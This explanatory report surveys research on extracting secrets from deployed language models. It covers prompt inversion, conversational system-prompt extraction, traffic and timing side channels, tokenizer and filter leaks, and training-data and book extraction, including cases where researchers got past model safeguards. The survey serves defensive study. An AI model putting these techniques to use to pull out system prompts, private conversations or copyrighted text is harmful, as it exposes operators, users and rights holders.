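### The first inverter

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, an inverter, to turn next-token probabilities back into prompts. They started from T5, an open language model with 222 million parameters, and trained it on 2.33 million prompts paired with the probabilities that Meta's Llama 2 produced after each one. They used both the base version of Llama 2, which simply continues text, and the chat version, each with 7 billion parameters.

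The inverter recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat model. Many of its mistakes kept the prompt's structure but changed the details. For example, it turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out into one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It did worse on prompts unlike its training data, such as requests to write code, of which it recovered 8% to 11% exactly.

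Prompt recovery fell steeply when the inverter received less information. When the researchers removed all but the most likely tokens, it performed poorly until they restored almost the whole distribution. An API that returns the top 20 logprobs would therefore have given this inverter very little useful information. In a simulation on their own copy of Llama 2, the researchers used logit bias to recover the probabilities that an API had withheld, but this took a great many requests. When they trained an inverter on a single text answer per prompt, it recovered no prompts exactly. They didn't test a commercial service.

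Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always output its most likely token. Later work showed that text reveals more about the prompt than their single-answer experiment suggested.

### More output, more of the prompt

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, gave their inverter 64 text answers per prompt instead of one. Without seeing any probabilities, it exactly recovered 21% of prompts to the Llama 2 chat model and 41% of prompts to the base model. Each answer is drawn from the same distribution, so many answers together reveal some of what the probabilities would have shown directly. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 made almost no difference.

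In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) went back to probabilities but used those for many successive tokens of the answer. Parts of a prompt may leave little trace until later in the answer. In one of their examples, the inverter detected the word "afraid" in the prompt only when the model's answer reached the word "fear".

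Because of the low-rank pattern behind the 2024 attacks, the 32,000 probabilities Llama 2 produces for each token can be reconstructed from about 4,100 numbers. This saves enough space that Nazir and colleagues could give their inverter up to 64 steps of an answer, where Morris and colleagues had used one.

The table shows how many prompts to the Llama 2 chat model each method recovered exactly.

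| Prompts | Morris and colleagues: probabilities for one token | Zhang and colleagues: 64 text answers | Nazir and colleagues: probabilities for 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 23% | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations from an Anthropic safety dataset | 7% | 1% | 13% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the extra steps. When given probabilities for only one token, the new method recovered 24% of the prompts in the first row, about the same as the old method.

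Newer models may be harder to invert. An inverter trained on 16 steps and tested on 32 recovered 45% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat but only 33% from Llama 3 Instruct. On code, the figures were 57% and 22%. Nazir and colleagues suspect the reason is Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training, though they call these results preliminary.

The method was tested only on open models. It needs logprobs for several thousand fixed tokens at every step of the answer, and the paper acknowledges that a provider can block it by removing logit bias. The strongest commercial models no longer return any logprobs, so the method as published can't be used on them.

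### System prompts are harder

Most prompts in these experiments were short questions or requests like those a user types. An operator's system prompt is usually longer, and the model follows it while answering a question about something else.

Researchers often score partial recovery with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that belong in the original with the share of original tokens recovered. This score captures little about meaning. If the hidden instruction is "Never discuss prices" and the recovered text is "Always discuss prices", two of the three words match and the score is 67%. Some researchers therefore also use another language model to judge whether the original and recovered prompts would produce similar answers.

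| Work | Hidden system prompts | Model | Token F1 | Judged to produce similar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic | GPT-3.5 (commercial) | 74% | 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real, from OpenAI's GPT Store | GPT-3.5 (commercial) | 38% | 66% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Real, from OpenAI's GPT Store | Llama 2 Chat (open) | 34% | Not reported |

The synthetic prompts make the task look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them from app descriptions, following one set of instructions, and the inverter trained on 25,000 others written the same way. The token score fell by half on real prompts. The 66% for real prompts is 19 out of 29, so it is a rough figure, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the judging model often made mistakes.

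Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a deployed service. They sent questions an ordinary customer might ask through OpenAI's commercial API. The same inverter also worked on GPT-4, with a token score of 61% on synthetic prompts. But they supplied the hidden prompts themselves to imitate apps, and didn't try to recover the prompt of an app someone else was running.

Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder to recover because training discourages models from revealing them. Length probably matters too, since Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that recovery generally declined as user prompts got longer.

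In their November 2025 paper, Ye and colleagues also offer a different way to invert text, using the target model itself to write out the prompt rather than training a separate model to do it. They reason that a model that has learned to get from questions to answers must represent both in a way that also links answers back to questions. They train only a small encoder, which condenses several answers to the same hidden prompt into a representation of their shared meaning. The target model then turns this representation into a prompt.

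On 500 synthetic system prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, the judging model rated 94% of the recovered versions as similar in effect, compared with 79% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Two of the 500 prompts (0.4%) were recovered exactly. The method seems very good at producing a working substitute, but it almost never recovers the operator's exact wording.

It also requires the target model's weights, which rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini. This requirement is realistic for an app built on an open model, because anyone can download the weights and collect answers from the app. Ye and colleagues tested only open models and did not test them through a live service.

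In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an existing extraction method works on modern system prompts. Their 150 prompts ranged from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, with tool descriptions and safety rules. Recovery declined as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also declined when the user saw only a processed final answer, such as "Done" after an agent books a flight, without the model's reasoning or tool-use records.

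### What the answers can't contain

Some prompts can't be recovered from a model's text output because different prompts can produce the same answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". Asking more questions helps only if different hidden prompts would lead to different answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells a model to act as a historian until the user types a particular keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. Someone who doesn't know the keyword could collect thousands of answers and recover only the historian instructions. Similarly, text-only inversion is a poor way to find a password in a system prompt, because a password the model never uses has little effect on its outputs.

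Inverters also tend to lose accuracy when they are applied to a new model. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on Llama 2 Chat and tested it on a Mistral model, where it scored a token F1 of 38% on ordinary prompts, compared with 61% for the text-only method. The researchers suggest that an inverter trained on probabilities learns quirks of one model, whereas one trained on text has to learn more general patterns.

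Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, report the same problem for text. They trained an inverter to predict each token from those that follow it, so that it could work backwards from an answer to the prompt. Given a single answer from a small open Qwen model, it scored 65% on "exact match" across 100 short user prompts. The score was 17% on answers from Llama 2 Chat. Exact recovery also dropped substantially on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the recovered prompts stayed close in meaning.

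The 65% score can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, although the paper defines it that way. If 65% of prompts were recovered in full, the average token F1 would be at least 65%, because a perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%. The paper reports an average of 64%. The score may instead count matching tokens. Suhail and colleagues didn't test system prompts.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) say in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method can reliably recover an input from a model's text or logits alone. Their own search uses both the model's weights and its logits, and recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens, which is far shorter than most commercial system prompts.

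### Asking is easier

For most models, the exact wording of a system prompt can be obtained without inverting anything. The Nevan project (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*) tested nearly every text model available through OpenRouter in October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the code through conversation.

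Of 363 models, 17 couldn't be tested. Of the remaining 346, 296 (86%) revealed the code. The 50 that didn't included many of the newest frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, GPT-5.4 revealed the code even though the earlier GPT-5 did not.

The study measures whether a model can fail but not how often, because the agent kept trying different approaches and needed only one to succeed. The 50 models that resisted might fail under an approach it didn't try. A model might also protect a customer's medical records better than a meaningless string. Serpa and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also observed that a pattern of refusals can itself be informative, because how a model declines may depend on the secret it is protecting.

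The models were live services, but the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves. Other work has extracted prompts from real products. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that found 31 of 36 commercial AI apps vulnerable to attacks, including prompt theft. Ten of the vendors confirmed the problem. Public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub now hold the reported system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding assistants Cursor and Devin.

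Inversion is therefore a minor threat to most operators today. It matters mainly because defences against conversational extraction don't stop it. An operator can train a model to refuse requests for its prompt and filter out answers that quote it, but Zhang and colleagues needed only normal answers to normal questions. As models get better at refusing to reveal their prompts in conversation, inversion may become more important, though it still wouldn't yield the exact text.

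### What operators should assume

An operator should assume that a determined user can read the system prompt. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, says the prompt "should not be considered a secret". Passwords, API keys and customer data don't belong in it, even with strict instructions to protect them. Serpa and colleagues add that a rule in the prompt may fail even if nobody reads it, because a user who can persuade a model to ignore one instruction may be able to persuade it to ignore others. For example, if a refund above $500 needs a manager's approval, ordinary software outside the model should enforce that rule.

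Keeping the wording private also protects a business less than it might expect. Inversion is best at recovering a prompt that has the same effect as the original, and such a prompt is probably enough for a competitor to imitate a product that is little more than its system prompt.

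## What do response timing and encrypted traffic give away?

Response timing and encrypted traffic mostly expose users' conversations. Someone watching the traffic can sometimes tell what a conversation is about or which model is answering, but none of the studies below recovered weights or any other part of a model.

### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

Websites and APIs normally encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). The ciphers TLS commonly uses scramble a message's content but add only a fixed overhead to its length. Encryption also doesn't affect when a message is sent.

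Researchers have known for decades that encrypted traffic leaks information. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) credits Hintz with showing in 2002 that an observer could identify encrypted web pages from their traffic patterns. Later methods identified websites with 91% to 95% accuracy under controlled conditions.

Streamed answers reveal more to an observer than answers sent all at once. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that most services send each token as soon as it is ready. Suppose the answer is "The capital is Paris", sent as four tokens of 3, 8, 3 and 6 characters (counting spaces), and each packet has an overhead of 100 bytes. The observer sees packets of 103, 108, 103 and 106 bytes and when each one arrives. If the service sent the whole answer at once, the observer would see one packet of 120 bytes.

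*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack that reconstructed about 27% of models' answers from token lengths alone.

Researchers have used these signals to learn about both users and deployments:

| Signal | About a user | About the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of packet sizes and times | Topic or type of request | Which model is answering |
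| Total response time | Language of a translation, result of a classification | Nothing shown in these studies |
| Number of tokens sent at each step | Which of a known set of questions the user asked | Settings of the speed-up method, contents of its datastore |

### Recognising a topic

*Whisper Leak*, which two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

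They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged. A classifier that scores 100% can find every conversation about the topic without a false alarm. The paper says 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

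Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

A sensitive topic would be much rarer in real traffic than in this experiment, so the researchers estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify 20% of those conversations with 100% precision.

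This projection is fragile. The results suggest a test set of about 2,300 unrelated questions, too few to show that 10,000 would produce no false alarms. A single false alarm in the test would imply about four per 10,000 unrelated conversations and reduce the projected precision from 100% to below 5%. The paper also compared money laundering with randomly chosen topics, so it doesn't show whether an observer could tell money laundering from a similar subject such as tax evasion.

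A real observer might have advantages that the researchers didn't. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations from one model, their classifiers kept improving as they added training data, so an observer who collected more might do better. An observer could also watch the same person over many conversations and wait for repeated matches.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the type of request instead of a single topic. They ran open models on their own server and sorted requests into six categories, such as summarising and writing code. Their classifiers used only the traffic from the model's answers and chose the right category about 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) They also had teams of AI agents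 work on ten kinds of task, and correctly identified the kind from the agents' traffic with the model about 85% of the time.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

The Microsoft researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper doesn't name, declined or never replied. All the main results date from before the fixes.

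OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, so packet size no longer directly reveals token length. Microsoft adopted the same method for Azure, and Mistral adopted a similar one. Cloudflare had already introduced random padding in 2024 in response to the token-length attack.

*Whisper Leak* tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, using Microsoft's version for padding and OpenAI's for the other two:

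| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each streamed piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers tested padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated token batching and packet injection on recorded traffic. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk. Injecting packets did not delay the real tokens, but it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

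Some providers already batched tokens, probably for efficiency, but this didn't reliably protect against the attack. The attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent nearly 18.

Microsoft says it has verified that padding on Azure reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The score of 92.9% with padding isn't enough to confirm this. The same model scored 93.4% without padding in the main experiment, where the researchers projected that an observer could catch 5% of the relevant conversations without a false alarm. They didn't publish the equivalent projection for padded traffic.

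*NetEcho* (2025) reports much more serious leaks, despite the defences that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek had deployed. It recovered an average of about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Pouryousef and colleagues describe its method as probing a service in advance, then matching traffic to text. This approach probably works better for specialised applications, where users ask similar questions, than for a general chatbot.

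### The length of an answer

Turning off streaming hides the size of each token but not how long the whole answer takes. Longer answers generally take longer because a model generates one token at a time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed in *Time Will Tell* that the total response time can reveal something about the answer's content.

Suppose a company uses a model to label customers' messages as complaints or ordinary enquiries and to explain each decision. If the explanations for complaints tend to be longer, a slow response suggests a complaint. In a test of this kind of two-way classification on GPT-4o over the internet, guesses based on response time were correct 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

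The correlation between GPT-4o's response time and the length of its answers was only 0.37, compared with at least 0.987 for models on the researchers' own machine. The researchers therefore had to keep measuring the service's speed and correct for changes. When they used exact token counts instead of timing, they identified the label 86.9% of the time on five of the tasks.

The GPT-4o results appear to depend partly on the sample answers in the prompt, which operators often include to show a model what they want. The researchers wrote samples whose lengths exaggerated the model's natural tendency to give longer explanations for one label. With samples of equal length, exact token counts identified the label only 63% to 67% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

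Translation leaks the target language in a similar way, because the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues ran three open translation models on a server in Oregon and sent them text from Ohio. From the timing and total length of 50 translations, they identified the target language 76% to 83% of the time, and Chinese and Russian every time. Accuracy was much lower with a single translation. Even with exact token counts, they identified one model's target language only 48% of the time.

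Instructing GPT-4o to give a 60-word explanation lowered the attack's success rate on three of the most vulnerable tasks from 88% to 62%. The same instruction didn't help with Gemma.

Answer length can also leak through hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program on one graphics processor that inferred how much text a model was generating on another, because the two shared main memory. An ordinary API customer couldn't run such a program on the provider's machines.

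### Services that draft ahead

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A process that uses less compute drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step, keeping those it accepts. If the draft after "The capital of France is" reads "Paris, a city on the Seine" and the main model accepts it, the service can send several tokens together. If the main model rejects the first word, the service sends only one token, generated by the main model.

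Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Wei and colleagues report that it makes models two to five times faster and that Google and Cerebras, a chip company, use it. But someone watching the encrypted traffic can then tell from packet sizes which parts of an answer were easy to predict, and that pattern depends on the question.

The researchers tested four speculative decoding schemes with 50 questions about diseases. At a low temperature, an observer could identify the question from packet sizes between 78% and 100% of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 2% by chance. The observer knew the list of questions and had recorded the traffic for each one beforehand. When users asked the same questions in different words, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% on the three schemes tested.

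Making every token the same length doesn't stop this leak, because the number of tokens in each packet still varies. With this defence, the researchers could still identify the question about 80% of the time on one scheme at a low temperature. Padding every packet to the same size reduced their accuracy to chance but made the text portion of each packet 230 times larger.

Speculative decoding can also reveal how the provider has set up its service. Wei and colleagues assumed an ordinary user who could see how many tokens arrived at each step. They inferred two settings of a scheme called lookahead decoding. One was how many tokens it drafts at once, which they inferred from the largest group that arrived together. They already knew which scheme they were testing. An outsider might be able to identify the scheme, since different schemes produce somewhat different patterns, but the experiment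 didn't test this.

Another scheme, REST, can leak stored text. It copies its drafts from a datastore of existing documents or conversations. When several tokens arrive together, they come from a correct draft, so the user learns that the datastore contains that sequence. The researchers used a public collection of 120,000 chatbot conversations as the datastore and recovered more than 25 tokens a second, collecting about 200,000 different sequences in three hours.

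A company that filled such a datastore with customers' conversations or internal documents could expose them this way. However, the speed is a poor measure of how much valuable text would leak, because many of the sequences may be ordinary phrases and the method can confirm stored text only if the model generates it. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public or anonymised text in the datastore.

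They ran all these experiments on open models and servers they controlled, not on commercial services. According to their paper, Carlini and Nasr separately showed in 2024 that timing differences caused by such speed-ups leaked information from commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

### Which model is answering?

The timing of tokens in a streamed answer can help identify the model that produced it. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a way for customers to check that a reseller is giving them the model they paid for.

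Researchers timed 16 small open models on one graphics processor. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 2.9 milliseconds per token, while Gemma 2 9B averaged 9.9. Larger models were generally slower, but even models of similar size had distinguishable timing patterns. When the researchers sent the answers from Qatar to Sweden over the internet, network delays hid most of these differences, so they had to train a classifier on 36 measurements of packet timing and size to tell the models apart.

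They then tried ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They trained a classifier on one set of traffic and tested it on new recordings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85% for traffic recorded on a different day, 74% from a different country and 71% through a VPN.

These scores may overstate how much the rhythm reveals about the models themselves. The researchers used each company's own website, so some of the differences could come from the companies' servers and software. The network address also often shows which company a user is contacting, unless a VPN or reseller hides it. Distinguishing between models from the same company would reveal more, but the classifier made most of its mistakes on those models.

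Pouryousef and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running ten open models on the same server. They identified the right model 97.7% of the time, and 92% of the time with 20 models. They could also distinguish two models with the same architecture that differed only in their later training, and most errors confused models with different architectures. The traffic therefore identifies a particular deployed system, including its training and how it splits text into tokens, rather than its architecture.

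This kind of identification also requires sample traffic from every candidate model. Unlike depth estimates based on time to first token, it doesn't measure any property of an unknown model. The rhythm can also change if a provider changes its hardware, and Alhazbi and colleagues say the classifier might then need recalibrating.

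## Do filters, rate limits and usage fields leak training data or other secrets?

Filters can leak information about training data, as researchers have shown on a commercial product. Rate limits could in principle leak secrets, but there seems to be no published case of one exposing a model's internals. Usage fields, which show customers how many tokens they have used, mostly describe the customer's own requests.

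Debenedetti and colleagues studied four components around a model: filters that clean the training data, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, filters that block some answers, and filters that reject suspicious queries. In each case, how the system treats one piece of text depends on other people's text, so its behavior carries information about text the observer can't see.

### Filters that clean the training data

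Companies usually remove duplicates from their training data, partly because models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this privacy measure can itself cause a leak.

Suppose a filter deletes every copy of any picture that appears more than once in the training data. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular photo of a cat could slip in a copy labelled "dog". If the original is there, the filter deletes both. Otherwise the copy survives and the model learns to call that picture a dog.

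This observer needs both a customer's access and a way to get material into the training data, which is realistic when a company collects its data from the open web. The researchers tested the idea on small image classifiers that they trained themselves, with 250 target pictures. When the filter deleted all copies, they correctly identified 98% of the pictures that had been in the original data, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. This fell to 41% when the filter kept one copy of each exact duplicate. The best earlier method, tested without a filter, identified about 6% at the same false positive rate.

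The filter also broke differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can influence a model. Under this guarantee, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. The developer chooses ε, and a value of 1 gives a factor of about 2.7. When the researchers removed duplicates and then trained with a nominal ε of 1, they measured an actual ε of at least 7.5, or a factor of about 1,800. The gap arose because the guarantee covered only the training step, and in their test a single picture decided whether the filter removed many others before training began.

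Filters against sabotage can leak in a similar way. In federated learning, several participants train one model without pooling their data. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose contributions look alike, in case they are working together. In a small test with face photographs, an observer joined with pictures of a particular person and tried to tell whether that person's data was already in use. The observer was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong method that didn't use the leak.

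None of these experiments involved a deployed product. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated data poses a greater risk. *Curation Leaks* (2026) found a similar problem in newer methods that use a target dataset to choose training examples. The selection scores, the selected examples and the finished model all leaked information about the target dataset. Again, an attack is most practical when outsiders can add material to the pool of candidate examples.

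### What a tokenizer reveals

Most companies build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, joins the most frequent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words get their own tokens, but so does any odd string that appears often enough. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an ordinary customer could recover a model's secret vocabulary. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, and if the system cuts off anything beyond that limit, a customer can tell from the model's answers whether a text fits. The researchers used this to recover the whole vocabulary of GPT-2, which is public, so they could check the result. This took about 820 million queries, each of which had to take up most of GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. The same approach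 would cost far more on current models, whose limits are hundreds of times higher. The researchers didn't try it on a commercial service.

Tokenizers often don't need to be recovered, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have published theirs so that customers can check their bills, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains. A published tokenizer normally lists its tokens in the order they were created, which reveals a lot about the text it was trained on.

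Suppose "th" accounts for 20 of every 1,000 character pairs in English and 4 in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line accounts for 0 in English and 12 in code (the numbers are invented). If half the sample is code, "th" occurs 12 times per 1,000 pairs and the semicolon pair 6 times, so "th" becomes a token first. If 80% is code, "th" occurs 7.2 times and the semicolon pair 9.6 times, so the semicolon pair becomes a token first. Each position in the list therefore rules out some mixtures, and thousands of positions together leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures.

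*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this principle on tokenizers trained for the study on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guesses. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was about 1.4 points, because these kinds share most of their vocabulary.

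They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated training data | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English | OpenAI had filtered the data to English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% languages other than English | The models trained on a lot of code |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English | OpenAI had described the model as more multilingual |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% languages other than English | Mistral had designed it for multilingual use |
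| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English | Very little |

The estimates fit what the companies had said about languages and code, but the method did worse on different kinds of English text. Meta had reported that about 82% of the training data for its first LLaMA model came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% and 23% for the tokenizer's training data. They suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures. The estimates may also be wrong, because the method's errors grow when the researchers' sample texts differ from the ones the company used. When Wikipedia articles stood in for web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. Either way, the figures describe the tokenizer's data and are only indirect evidence about the model's.

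A tokenizer can also reveal whether a dataset was in the sample it was trained on. Common words get tokens whatever the sample contains, but a rare string gets one only if a source in the sample uses it often. Tong and colleagues tried to identify the websites a tokenizer had learned from. Given one website from the sample and one from outside it, their best method ranked the one from the sample higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 88% on the same benchmark of 4,133 websites by concentrating on rare tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, they identified 37% of the websites in the sample.

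Those results are for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. With 80,000, Jain and colleagues' figure was 75%, so the larger vocabularies that companies now prefer leak more. Both groups trained their own tokenizers and assumed that the observer could collect similar text. Tong and colleagues also found revealing tokens in commercial vocabularies, such as the Reddit username "davidjl" in OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot check a conclusion about a whole dataset.

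### Filters that block training text

Some services use a filter to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. If the filter works perfectly, any passage the model produces can't have been in the training data. A passage that the model normally produces without the filter but not with it was probably in the training data.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on GitHub Copilot with only an ordinary user's access. They chose a popular open-source project with dated changes and checked which pieces of code Copilot could reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce every change they tested from after October 2021, so GitHub had probably collected the training data around then. The matching cutoff date of other OpenAI models of the time supports this conclusion. Copilot also reproduced some older code, perhaps because its filter matched text only approximately, so the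 result for any single piece of code was less reliable than the overall date.

The researchers tested only this one of the four components in a deployed product. They knew of no other widely used filter that compared answers with a model's entire training data.

A filter can even leak text that the model never learned. In a simulation with open models, the researchers added 1,000 private keys, which are secret codes for logging in to computers, to a filter's list of forbidden text, but didn't train the models on them. An observer who knew only the standard opening line of a key file recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped, because the filter used the secret text directly.

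### Training text in ordinary answers

Without a filter to exploit, an observer can recover only what the model has memorised and can be induced to repeat, though that can still be a lot. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an unusual type of request made gpt-3.5-turbo abandon its conversational style and sometimes recite text from its training data. For $200, they obtained more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

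The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. This probably missed about half of the memorised text, because when they searched the web by hand for 494 pieces of output, they found 150, of which only 70 were in their collection. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

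The model had looked safe in an earlier test, where copied passages made up only 0.02% of its output. Even when the researchers gave it the beginning of a passage that it had already recited, it continued correctly just 3.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a closely related model with less chat training. Chat training had made the model less likely to recite the text but had not removed the text from its weights.

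Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method didn't work on any other production model they tried. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presents two methods and reports extracting thousands of training examples from popular commercial models.

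Commercial models have also recited whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models a short opening passage from a book and asked them to continue. These were their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
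|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by overall risk. This book was also an unusually easy target, since earlier work had shown that an open Llama model had memorised it. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books in all, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. However, they recovered nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

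A model can appear to recite its training data when it is only copying from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models repeat text in the prompt equally well whether or not it was in their training data, and recommends comparing the two cases before claiming extraction. Copying can't explain the book results, because the researchers supplied only the opening words. They also counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

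The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems 90 days later. All four models are now old, so the results don't show how much text current models would reproduce.

A model's ability to recite a book can matter in court even if the book is easy to buy. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in two American copyright cases noted a lack of convincing evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. A German court has found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published.

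### Filters and limits that pool users

Some attacks on a model require many similar queries, so a service may reject queries that closely resemble earlier ones. Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers, compares each query with earlier queries from all users, because an attacker could otherwise spread the queries over several accounts. So anyone with a copy of a picture can submit it and infer from a rejection that somebody has probably submitted it before.

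Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a classifier of their own. They submitted 1,000 pictures as ordinary users, then used the filter's rejections to tell them apart from 1,000 others without error. The same weakness affects tools that recognise a model's writing by comparing a text with everything the model has written for its users. As with a shared prompt cache, the observer can only confirm a text they already have.

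Keeping a separate record for each user would stop this leak of other people's queries but would let attackers avoid detection by opening more accounts. The model-copying detectors that Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed worked this way.

Rate limits involve the same choice. Carlini and colleagues considered stopping their 2024 method by capping the number of logit-bias requests a customer could make about any one prompt. They identified two ways such a cap could leak information.

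A rate limit based on a secret can reveal the secret. Suppose a company allowed 800 requests per prompt for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,000, and 1,600 for a model with 8,000. A customer who knew the rule could learn the hidden dimension by counting requests until the service refused. To prevent this, the company would have to choose a limit that didn't depend on the model's real size.

Capping how many times the same prompt can be sent could also compromise users' privacy. To stop someone from getting around the cap with several accounts, the company would have to count requests from all customers together. A customer who reached the limit sooner than expected would then know that somebody else had been sending the same prompt.

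Carlini and colleagues raised both points as drawbacks of a possible defence. They didn't observe either leak in a real service, and OpenAI fixed the problem differently.

Providers usually use simpler limits, which cap the requests and tokens an organisation can use per minute, according to tianpan.co's *The Noisy Neighbor Is You* (2026), a blog post for engineers. One team's heavy use can therefore cause the service to refuse requests from another team in the same organisation. The second team can infer that their colleagues are busy, but they learn nothing about the model or other organisations.

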